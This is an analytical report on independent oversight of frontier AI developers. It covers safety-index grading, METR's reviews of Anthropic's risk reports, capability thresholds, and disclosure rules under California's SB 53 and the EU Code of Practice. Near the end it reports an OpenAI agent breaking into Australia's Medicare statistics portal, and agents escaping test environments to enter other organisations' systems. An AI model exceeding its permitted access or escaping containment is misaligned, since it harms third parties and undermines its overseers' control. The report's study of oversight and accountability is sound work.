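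Anthropic did better on safety frameworks, with a B- to OpenAI's C+. Reviewers found its framework the most detailed and gave it credit for the third-party checks. They marked OpenAI down because its leadership can overrule the internal group that advises on safety. This domain grades a company's published framework, while the other grades assessments the company has carried out, so the panel can credit Anthropic for promising outside review and also criticize it for the lack of it. Both judgments seem right. The overall score doesn't show the difference, and a reader who knew only that Anthropic came first would probably guess wrongly which company had more outsiders test its model.

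Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing and OpenAI got a B-. Anthropic publishes both the standing instructions it gives its model and a specification of how the model should behave, while OpenAI publishes only a specification. But reviewers in this domain also consider lobbying. They praised Anthropic's engagement on policy and criticised OpenAI for opposing a Californian safety bill and for changing its position on one in Illinois. Lobbying may be a good reason to mark a company down, but it doesn't affect how much outsiders can learn about the company's models.

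The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave both companies a B for risk assessment. The reason their grades later fell is unclear. The models were new, the survey asked more about testers' ties, and Trager had joined the panel. Anthropic also had not run a human trial for its newest model. The institute keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow a company over time, but without each panelist's grades, readers cannot tell whether the company changed or the graders did.

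### When a company does not answer

If a company doesn't answer the survey, the staff look for public evidence. If they find none, they enter "No public mention" or "Not specified", and the reviewers grade the company on the available information. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside tests, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer. All four got an F for risk assessment.

Taking part in the survey is also an indicator under information sharing, so not answering should directly lower a company's score. The effect is hard to see in the grades. Z.ai answered and got a D, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which did not answer. xAI had dropped from a C in the winter, when it did answer, but Z.ai also dropped, from a C-, while still answering. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of the winter edition,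 presented the participation of five companies as a win for transparency, and the same number answered in the summer.

Reviewers may learn little about a company's practices from its silence. Alibaba Cloud, for example, might test its models thoroughly without publishing the results. The institute concedes that it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. It says it chose indicators on which it could find meaningful differences between companies. It also accepts official reports as true because it cannot verify them, which it calls a significant limitation.

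The objection has little force for information sharing, because a company that tells outsiders nothing has failed at what the domain measures. It matters more for risk assessment, where the grade is meant to reflect the tests companies ran. Even there, giving silent companies the benefit of the doubt would be worse, because those with the most to hide would gain the most by not answering, and the rest would soon see the advantage. It would be better to mark grades that rest mostly on missing evidence, so that readers could distinguish a lack of testing from a lack of information.

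Chinese companies are harder to grade because they face binding rules on filings and security assessments, so a regulator may know things about a model that the public does not. The institute gave reviewers a summary of these rules and suggested that different legal expectations may partly explain why Chinese companies make few voluntary commitments. But it found no binding national rule that explicitly addresses the most extreme risks from advanced models, so a company's filings are weak evidence that it tests for those risks.

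Withholding an answer can even be safer for a company than answering candidly. The survey asked whether outside tests had finished before staff across the company began using the model. OpenAI said they finished afterwards, and the panel recommended that it assess the risks of internal use first. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify the timing and got no such recommendation. If that pattern continues, a company's lawyers will have a good argument for leaving awkward questions blank. Reviewers could weaken that argument by marking down a blank at least as much as an unwelcome answer.

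### The panel and the publisher

A different panel of seven experts could easily give different grades. Reviewers choose their own weights, and not all of them grade every domain, so one strict reviewer can noticeably lower an average. They also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgment and keeping grades consistent. To address it, the institute describes what each letter grade means and publishes the full evidence sheets and survey answers, which let readers judge the facts themselves.

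The sheets are valuable partly because the summary is not always accurate. It says only OpenAI disclosed whether outside tests came before internal use, although Meta had answered that its tests did. It also praises Meta for bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but according to the evidence sheet, Meta's programme covers only privacy and security flaws. Neither error would change the ranking, but both concern outside scrutiny, and a reader would have to check the appendices to notice them.

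The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, also campaigns on AI. Its home page promotes a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" and invites visitors to take action. When the institute released one edition of the index, its president, Max Tegmark, said that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants" and were lobbying against binding standards, according to American Bazaar. A company with a poor grade can fairly ask whether the institute wanted that result.

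The institute responds that it leaves the grading to independent experts, chosen for their knowledge and lack of conflicts of interest. This helps, but the institute still chooses the experts, the indicators and the evidence they see. Its preferences are easiest to see in the indicators for information sharing. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Another covers the company's positions on safety laws, so a company that published all its test results could still lose marks for opposing a bill.

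These choices are a reason to treat the information sharing grade as a mixture of openness and policy. They cast much less doubt on the evidence about outside testing, because the companies supplied most of it themselves. OpenAI had no motive to understate the independence of its testers, and Z.ai had no motive to falsely report a lack of testing. For transparency and external scrutiny, the survey answers are more useful than the letter grades, and a reader who distrusts the institute can still use them.

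## Outside review of threshold determinations: Anthropic's risk reports and system cards

The summer 2026 AI Safety Index listed independent review of safety evaluations as "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. This was a little harsh on Anthropic, because three outside reviews of its risk reports were already public. The earliest was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). None of the three dealt with biological weapons, but they did assess Anthropic's conclusions, which very few outsiders have been able to do at any company.

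### Testing, vetting, replicating and judging

The phrase "third-party evaluation" covers four different jobs. Outsiders can test the model themselves with their own questions. They can vet the protocol by reading the company's test plan before anyone runs the test and objecting to its weak points. They can replicate the company's result by running the same test again. Or they can judge whether the evidence as a whole supports the company's conclusion about the threshold.

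Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier, pays for outside review of everything except its conclusion. A biosecurity firm tests Heron with its own questions and finds it about as knowledgeable as a graduate student. Two statisticians read the plan for the volunteer trial and persuade the company to double the time each volunteer gets. A university then repeats the trial with sixty new volunteers and gets results within a percentage point of the company's, which were 46% of steps right with Heron and 31% with a search engine. The system card can truthfully name three outside organisations, but the company alone concluded that Heron doesn't "significantly help" anyone make a weapon, because its users still failed at most of the steps.

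The company asked none of them about that conclusion, which is open to dispute. Suppose a real attempt takes five steps in a row, and people succeed at each one independently at the average rate. Someone with a search engine would finish about 0.3% of the time (0.31⁵), and someone with Heron about 2% of the time (0.46⁵). The company can say that 98% of Heron's users would fail, while a critic can say that Heron makes success seven times as likely. The independence assumption is crude, but a better one wouldn't settle the argument. Both sides agree on the data, so further testing would not help much. If no outsider judges the conclusion, the company, which wants to sell the model, will decide what "significantly" means.

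### When Anthropic must ask for a review

Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 as version 3.0 and had revised it four times by July. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each kind of catastrophic risk, the report covers the evidence about Anthropic's models, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. Anthropic also has to say whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, and why the benefits justify the risk. Its own experts draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision.

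Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded crosses the threshold for automated AI research and development (R&D), and the public version omits too much for readers to meaningfully assess whether they agree with the company. In other cases, Anthropic promises only to "work toward a practice" of outside review, which it calls an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

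Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, has also been able to request a review. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and thought it should at least do so next time.

The first condition is odd because it doesn't require Anthropic to let an outsider check a decision that no model has crossed the R&D threshold, which is the decision a company has the most incentive to get wrong. Decisions about the chemical and biological weapons thresholds don't require outside review, whichever way Anthropic decides.

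The terms are much better once a review begins. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, but the Trust must approve them, and the policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company. At least one reviewer sees each section without redactions, except those required by the law or Anthropic's legal rights. The reviewers say whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and where they disagree. They also say whether the public version's redactions are reasonable, without revealing what they cover. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. It can stop reviewers from disclosing confidential information but not from criticising the company.

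The review still comes late. After the chief executive approves a report, Anthropic sends it to the board and the Trust, and sends it to outside reviewers within a week of that. Risk Reports are also scheduled separately from model releases, so a reviewer who finds a serious error will often be asking Anthropic to reconsider a decision it has already acted on. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust do theirs, and that it may later require this.

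### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in any field. The fear is that AI could greatly speed up research on weapons or on AI itself. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, examines that argument but not the two sections on chemical and biological weapons.

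METR saw more than the public could. Anthropic gave it an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and the questions from a staff survey. METR could also use material from its earlier review of the model's sabotage risk, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of the earlier report and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to keep any of this private.

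The survey mattered because most of Anthropic's tests of how well a model works on its own had become too easy for Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) had already acknowledged in February that ruling out its AI R&D threshold took more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

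Five of them had at first answered differently. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR objected to this and to Anthropic's decision to follow up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic pressed them hard, although it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

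A bigger fault was that the questionnaire's lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all sixteen respondents had put the chance at 40%, the result would have been a unanimous no, which is far from enough to show that a risk is very low. The wording was also a problem, because staff were told at the top that the survey was a main input for ruling a higher safety level in or out, and the key table was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's controlled trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had also made it doubt that people can estimate such effects on their own work.

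METR then questioned what Anthropic inferred from the survey. Even if Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, a model that ran every experiment while humans chose the direction might still speed up AI progress enormously. METR also thought Anthropic was probably right to use AI research as an early proxy for research in other dangerous fields, but said this needed an argument.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own measurements of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. It would likely have disagreed with Anthropic if it had considered only the evidence in the original report. Reporting only that METR endorsed the conclusion would omit most of what it found. Its reliance on public use also matters for later models, because a company deciding whether to release a new model doesn't yet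 have that evidence.

The review took seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April. METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections as a result, stating clearly that one employee had not directly answered and adding the word "modest" to its description of the improvements to the model's tools. METR dropped the two matching objections in an updated version of the review, but METR (2026) recommended that readers use the original. METR (2026) noted in March that Anthropic had similarly sent a revised draft of the report during METR's sabotage review.

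The review was useful even though it produced only two small corrections in seven weeks and its objections to the survey's design could help only with the next survey. Its readers learned that a confident sentence in an official report rested on a miscounted answer, which they could not have learned from the company's summary. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish the review without redactions when it had the right to veto it.

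### The August report: a threshold with a number

By its next report, Anthropic had made the R&D threshold more precise. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one year, measured against both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to the work.

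Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers its models as of 15 July. It includes a section in which Claude reviews the misalignment assessment, though this is not an outside review. Anthropic said in the report that it didn't believe its models had reached the two-years-in-one threshold, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, and it invited METR to examine the claim. METR spent about eleven weeks examining internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

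In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to her to have been crossed already.

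METR's figures show that the determination was close. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reported that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was a doubling (range 1.3 to 3), and it attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had given an estimate of at least 1.5. All of these figures are later than July, so they don't prove that Anthropic was wrong at the time. People within METR also disagreed about the estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

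Even a precise threshold therefore left much to judgment, and Anthropic itself made the decision on which its duty to be reviewed depended. If Anthropic had concluded in August that the threshold was crossed, and the public report had left out enough, an outside review would have been compulsory. Anthropic concluded that the threshold was not crossed, so METR took part by invitation.

Readers cannot fully follow METR's reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted most of the argument behind the 80% figure, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go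 faster. He also promised an account of where Anthropic stands against its own policy.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the August report for METR in less depth. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. A company could describe both this review and the eleven-week investigation as "independent review by METR", so readers need to check the statement of access before the verdict.

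### Determinations on the company's word

In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, the company found that the model had reached the threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons but not the threshold for novel ones. The first threshold concerns significant help to people with a basic technical background. A model would reach the second if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom the policy suggests there may be only hundreds.

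The policy does not require Anthropic to have an outsider judge either conclusion. Outside review applies to Risk Reports, not system cards. METR's reviews deal with sabotage, misalignment and automated R&D, so they don't assess these conclusions either. Even if outsiders test a model's knowledge of biology thoroughly, the conclusion in the card is still Anthropic's, and readers have to take the company's word for it. That could change, since Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, a biology specialist, among the evaluators the company now works with.

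Anthropic's finding that Opus 5.5 crossed the non-novel weapons threshold is easier to believe than its finding that the model did not cross the novel-weapons threshold. The first finding requires Anthropic to maintain filters, access controls and extra security, and the filters annoy paying customers. In a reply to a critic that thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are and that competitors advertise looser ones. Anthropic has little to gain from falsely reporting that the model crossed this threshold, although a reputation for dangerously capable models may be good advertising. If it had found that the model also crossed the novel-weapons threshold, it would have had to extend these protections to more uses, so a second opinion would be most useful on that finding.

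Even a correct determination protects nobody if the safeguards are off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that lasted eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed it in the August report, in the section on chemical and biological weapons, which neither of METR's two reviews covers. An outside reader of that section could have asked how the company missed the problem for so long. (Whether staff follow the framework is a matter for adherence audits, which have their own section below.)

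OpenAI likewise decided for itself to place Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and announced the decision in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. Outsiders have no vote in the internal process described earlier. The public could compare the announcement with the published definition of Critical, but could not examine any results that OpenAI withheld. Testers with access to a version of a model with fewer safeguards can measure its capabilities, but they don't decide whether those capabilities reach the Critical level.

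Since OpenAI chose its strictest level, few people would suspect it of understating the danger on 1 September. It is harder to tell when Astra first met the definition of Critical. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a Critical model, so if the company classified Astra late, it applied the wrong rules until then. A reviewer with the dated test results could check this, but the public has only the date of the announcement.

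### The case against outside review

The most obvious drawback is delay. A company that held every new model for seven weeks while outsiders read the evidence could lose much of its lead over its rivals. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity safeguards, and that it probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. Outside review had nothing to do with that decision, but the example gives some idea of how much a delay can shrink a lead.

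Reviewers could do much of their work before the results exist. For Heron, they could agree in advance how large a gap between the two groups would count as significant, and then need only days to check the data against that figure. Such an agreement won't cover every surprise, so some determinations near a threshold will still justify a wait. The argument about release dates is also weaker for automated R&D, because the danger begins when a company uses the model internally, possibly months before customers can.

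Scarce expertise is a more serious problem. If only a few hundred people have the skills that define the novel-weapons threshold, few of them will be free to review a system card, and some will already work for the companies. METR said in its review of the February report that it lacked the relevant expertise in fields such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. Anthropic gave six METR employees deeper access in October. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would spend most of their time keeping up with the reading.

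Krell is surely right that six people can't check everything, and nobody should describe their work as if they had. But METR could notice without specialist knowledge that a survey's lowest answer was "less than 50%", or that Anthropic had counted a missing reply as a no, because it had access to the questionnaire and the patience to read it closely. For the parts that do need specialists, Anthropic's policy allows different reviewers to take different sections, but then it's possible that no reviewer will check all of an argument that spans sections. For example, Anthropic's claim that AI research is an early proxy for other dangerous research depends partly on how well its models do in biology, and METR had looked at only one side of that comparison.

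Companies also worry about leaks. Anthropic says some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and each extra reader could leak it. But the company's policy already requires it to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so six reviewers would increase the number of readers by at most 3%. The reviewers' computers may be less secure than the company's, which is a reason to have them work on the company's machines.

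A company that can redact a review to prevent leaks of training secrets could also use that right to hide embarrassing passages. For the November review, METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. This lets readers tell which of METR's conclusions rest on evidence they can't see.

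## California and the European Union: what is published, what goes to government, what may be withheld

Anthropic had agreed to let METR tell readers whether the company had removed anything from METR's November review. California now has a similar rule for developers' own documents. If a developer redacts a safety document it must publish, it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why.

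The rule is part of SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law specifically on the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

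The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as loss of control or help with biological weapons, and to report serious incidents. The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Anderljung, a co-author of GovAI's rubric, helped lead the drafting. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant to only a few companies. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

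### What California requires

| What the developer produces | Who receives it | When | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Permanently online; material changes within 30 days, with reasons | Trade secrets, and details whose release would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break the law |
| Transparency report on a model, with summaries of risk assessments, their results and outsiders' involvement | The public | By the time a new or substantially modified model is deployed | The same |
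| Summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | No redaction rule, but the developer owes only a summary |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery | No redaction rule |
| Report of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery | No redaction rule |

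Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if it doesn't. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Heron's developer, the invented company from earlier, promised to tighten security within "a reasonable period", which is much harder to breach than a promise to do it within 30 days. The law lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including the use of third parties to assess risks, but the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one.

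The duty to publish a transparency report is firmer. A large developer could no longer release a model without a system card, as xAI did with Grok 4, unless it published the same information elsewhere. But the law sets no minimum level of detail. Heron's card, which has a single sentence saying that the model did not reach the biology threshold, would probably fail because it summarises no assessment. Adding that the company had run a trial with sixty volunteers might fix that, and the company could still withhold the 46% and 31% figures.

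The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If most of the volunteers using Heron had given up after twenty minutes, a card that cited the trial as reassurance might be misleading even if every word was true. The company could still defend the statement as reasonable and made in good faith.

Requiring companies to explain redactions improves on the Seoul commitments, which let them withhold risky or commercially sensitive material without saying so. If Heron's developer writes that it removed the laboratory tasks because they could help someone make a weapon, a biologist can argue that the tasks are already in textbooks. The developer must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so it can't easily change its account later. But a company doesn't have to explain leaving a fact out of a summary, because that doesn't count as a redaction. This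 loophole is large, since most of what California requires companies to publish about a model's risks is in summary form.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or their own managers that it has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The engineer who finds that Heron's biology filter is off is probably protected, but the new protection doesn't cover telling a journalist.

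### What the European code requires

The recipient in Europe is usually the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

| What the developer produces | Who receives it | When | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and updates | AI Office | Within five business days of internal approval | Nothing |
| Model Report | AI Office | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later by exception | Only what national security law requires |
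| Outside evaluators' reports | AI Office, in the Model Report | With the Model Report | What existing confidentiality duties cover |
| Serious incident report | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | What other EU law requires |
| Summaries of the framework and Model Report | The public | No deadline, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |

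The Model Report contains far more than a Californian transparency report. The company must justify its conclusion that the risk is acceptable and say what would invalidate that justification. It must also include all test results relevant to understanding the risk and the methods used to obtain them. The AI Office would therefore receive Heron's test results of 46% and 31%. A company must generally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

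The Code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Suppose that 20 of the 30 volunteers who used Heron gave up early. If the AI Office received five of the 30 conversations at random, there would be only a 0.2% chance that none came from a volunteer who gave up. If just three volunteers had given up, the chance would be 57%. Five samples are therefore likely to reveal a common fault but will often miss a rare one, although the AI Office can ask for more.

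With all this, an official could review Heron's threshold determination, which its developer never commissioned anyone to do. But the Code does not require anyone at the AI Office to do this, and the report may not arrive until the day of release. Officials should see the framework slightly earlier, because the company must approve it at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. They could then object to the phrase "significantly help", because the Code requires companies to define their risk tiers in measurable terms.

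### Outside evaluators and the two exceptions

Companies that follow the Code must test a model themselves and also have independent outsiders test it. "Independent" means free of financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The Code doesn't forbid paying testers, but a small firm that earns most of its income from one developer would have trouble qualifying.

Testers must have adequate access, information and time. Where appropriate, their access should include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as suitable for most tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported giving their testers two to three weeks at most.

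A company can skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before July 2025. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must not know of any other reason to think it is more dangerous. This exception makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. It should rarely cover a new flagship, although the company makes the comparison itself.

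The second exception is for companies that can't find qualified testers despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. This exception is easier to abuse, because a company could offer low pay and a tight schedule, receive no suitable applications, and proceed without external testers. It would have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It would also have to justify the exception in its Model Report, so the AI Office could at least ask to see the terms of the call.

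After release, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, again including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The Code's time limit applies only to work on released models, but when companies pass pre-release testers' reports to the AI Office, they must let the testers keep control over publishing their findings.

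Neither California nor the Code requires an outside audit of whether a company follows its framework. The Code has companies assess their own adherence at least once a year. (The Illinois law goes further and has its own section below.)

### Telling the government and telling the public

California has stricter rules than the European Union on what companies must publish, but looser rules on what they must tell the government. Officials can see hazardous details that would be unsafe to publish, such as the exact tasks from Heron's trial.

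If a company notifies only an authority, the public has to trust officials to read the report, understand it and act on it. California's SB 53 gives little reason for that trust when it comes to internal use. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but not the summaries of risks from internal use. The office must restrict access to those summaries, and the law exempts them from public records requests. A worrying summary could therefore go unread for months without any outsider finding out.

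Publication and notification work best together, particularly for redactions. The AI Office holds the full Model Report, so it can compare the report with the public summary and see what the company left out. California requires companies to explain each redaction, which the EU does not, but California officials don't routinely receive the full text. Combining the two rules would be better, because the public would learn that something was missing and officials could check the company's reason against the full text.

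### "Will notify" and "aim to share"

Before these laws, what governments learned depended mostly on what each company promised voluntarily. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to notify a relevant US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than its standard ones. Google DeepMind says only that it "aim[s] to share" information about an unmitigated and material risk.

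Anthropic's wording was clearly better. An outsider who knew that a model had moved to stronger protections could ask whether the company had told the government, and the answer would be yes or no. Google DeepMind could share nothing and still say it had aimed to. Its condition is also narrower, because a company that believes its safeguards work will not describe the risk as unmitigated. But Anthropic set no deadline, didn't say what the notice would contain, and didn't commit to notifying governments outside the United States.

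Both promises also apply only if the company concludes that its model is dangerous. Heron's developer decided that Heron hadn't crossed the biology threshold, so under either wording it would have had nothing to report. The main legal duties, by contrast, apply when a company releases a model, whatever it has concluded. The AI Office gets a Model Report even on a model its developer considers harmless, a conclusion an outsider might want to check.

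### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, says the agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. It emailed the Australian government on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent was not believed to have accessed any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

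If the portal had belonged to an EU country, the Code would have given OpenAI five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when it became aware of its model's involvement. If OpenAI became aware on 12 August, its first report to the AI Office would have been due by 17 August, 24 days before it wrote to Australia. The report would have had to cover the dates, the victim, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, and OpenAI would have had to send updates at least every four weeks until it had dealt with the incident.

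OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, but that would be a weak argument that the breach wasn't serious, because by OpenAI's own account the agent could make a government server carry out instructions without a password. A stronger objection is that the AI Act may not cover such incidents at all. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute this, and *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) raises the same doubt about a report that OpenAI had already filed.

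California allows developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", which would have given OpenAI until 27 August. But the breach almost certainly wouldn't have counted as one under SB 53, so OpenAI could have complied with the law without telling anyone. Such an incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. The only other kind is a model deceiving its own developer to subvert its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that quietly breaks into someone else's server doesn't obviously do that.

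Even where the deadlines apply, they cover only part of the delay. OpenAI took 83 days to notify Australia, and 54 of them had passed by the date on which its security team is known to have recorded the breach. Both deadlines run from when the company finds out, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time. To limit this, the Code requires companies to track information that could reveal an incident. But a regulator would find it much harder to prove that a company should have noticed an incident than that it missed a deadline.

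The reports would also have gone to government rather than to the victim. California's go to a state office, and Europe's go to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. Neither text requires the company to tell the owner of the system its model broke into. A regulator might pass the warning on, but that would depend on goodwill, especially if the victim were on another continent.

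Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), but his own government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, according to Information Age. Some of that time went on sensible checks. A dedicated reporting channel, like the one California's law requires its Office of Emergency Services to set up, would probably have saved most of the remaining time.

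### Enforcement so far

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can restrict access to a model and that the maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue.

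The AI Office used its new powers within the month to send its first requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the AI Office asked developers about safety, security, independent outside testing and the monitoring of released models. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

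On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there were, which happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the main AI companies had answered the August questions and that her staff were analysing the replies. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had called the affair the first test of enforcement.

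Virkkunen explained the new questions by saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Journalists therefore revealed some cases that the Commission should have learned about through notification, which is a good argument for not relying on notification alone. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and formal investigations could follow.

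In 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce its first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies were involved. A low number would be hard to interpret, because an incident like the Medicare breach probably wouldn't be counted. Another state department must recommend updates to some of SB 53's definitions each year, but "critical safety incident" is not one of them.

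### What New York adds

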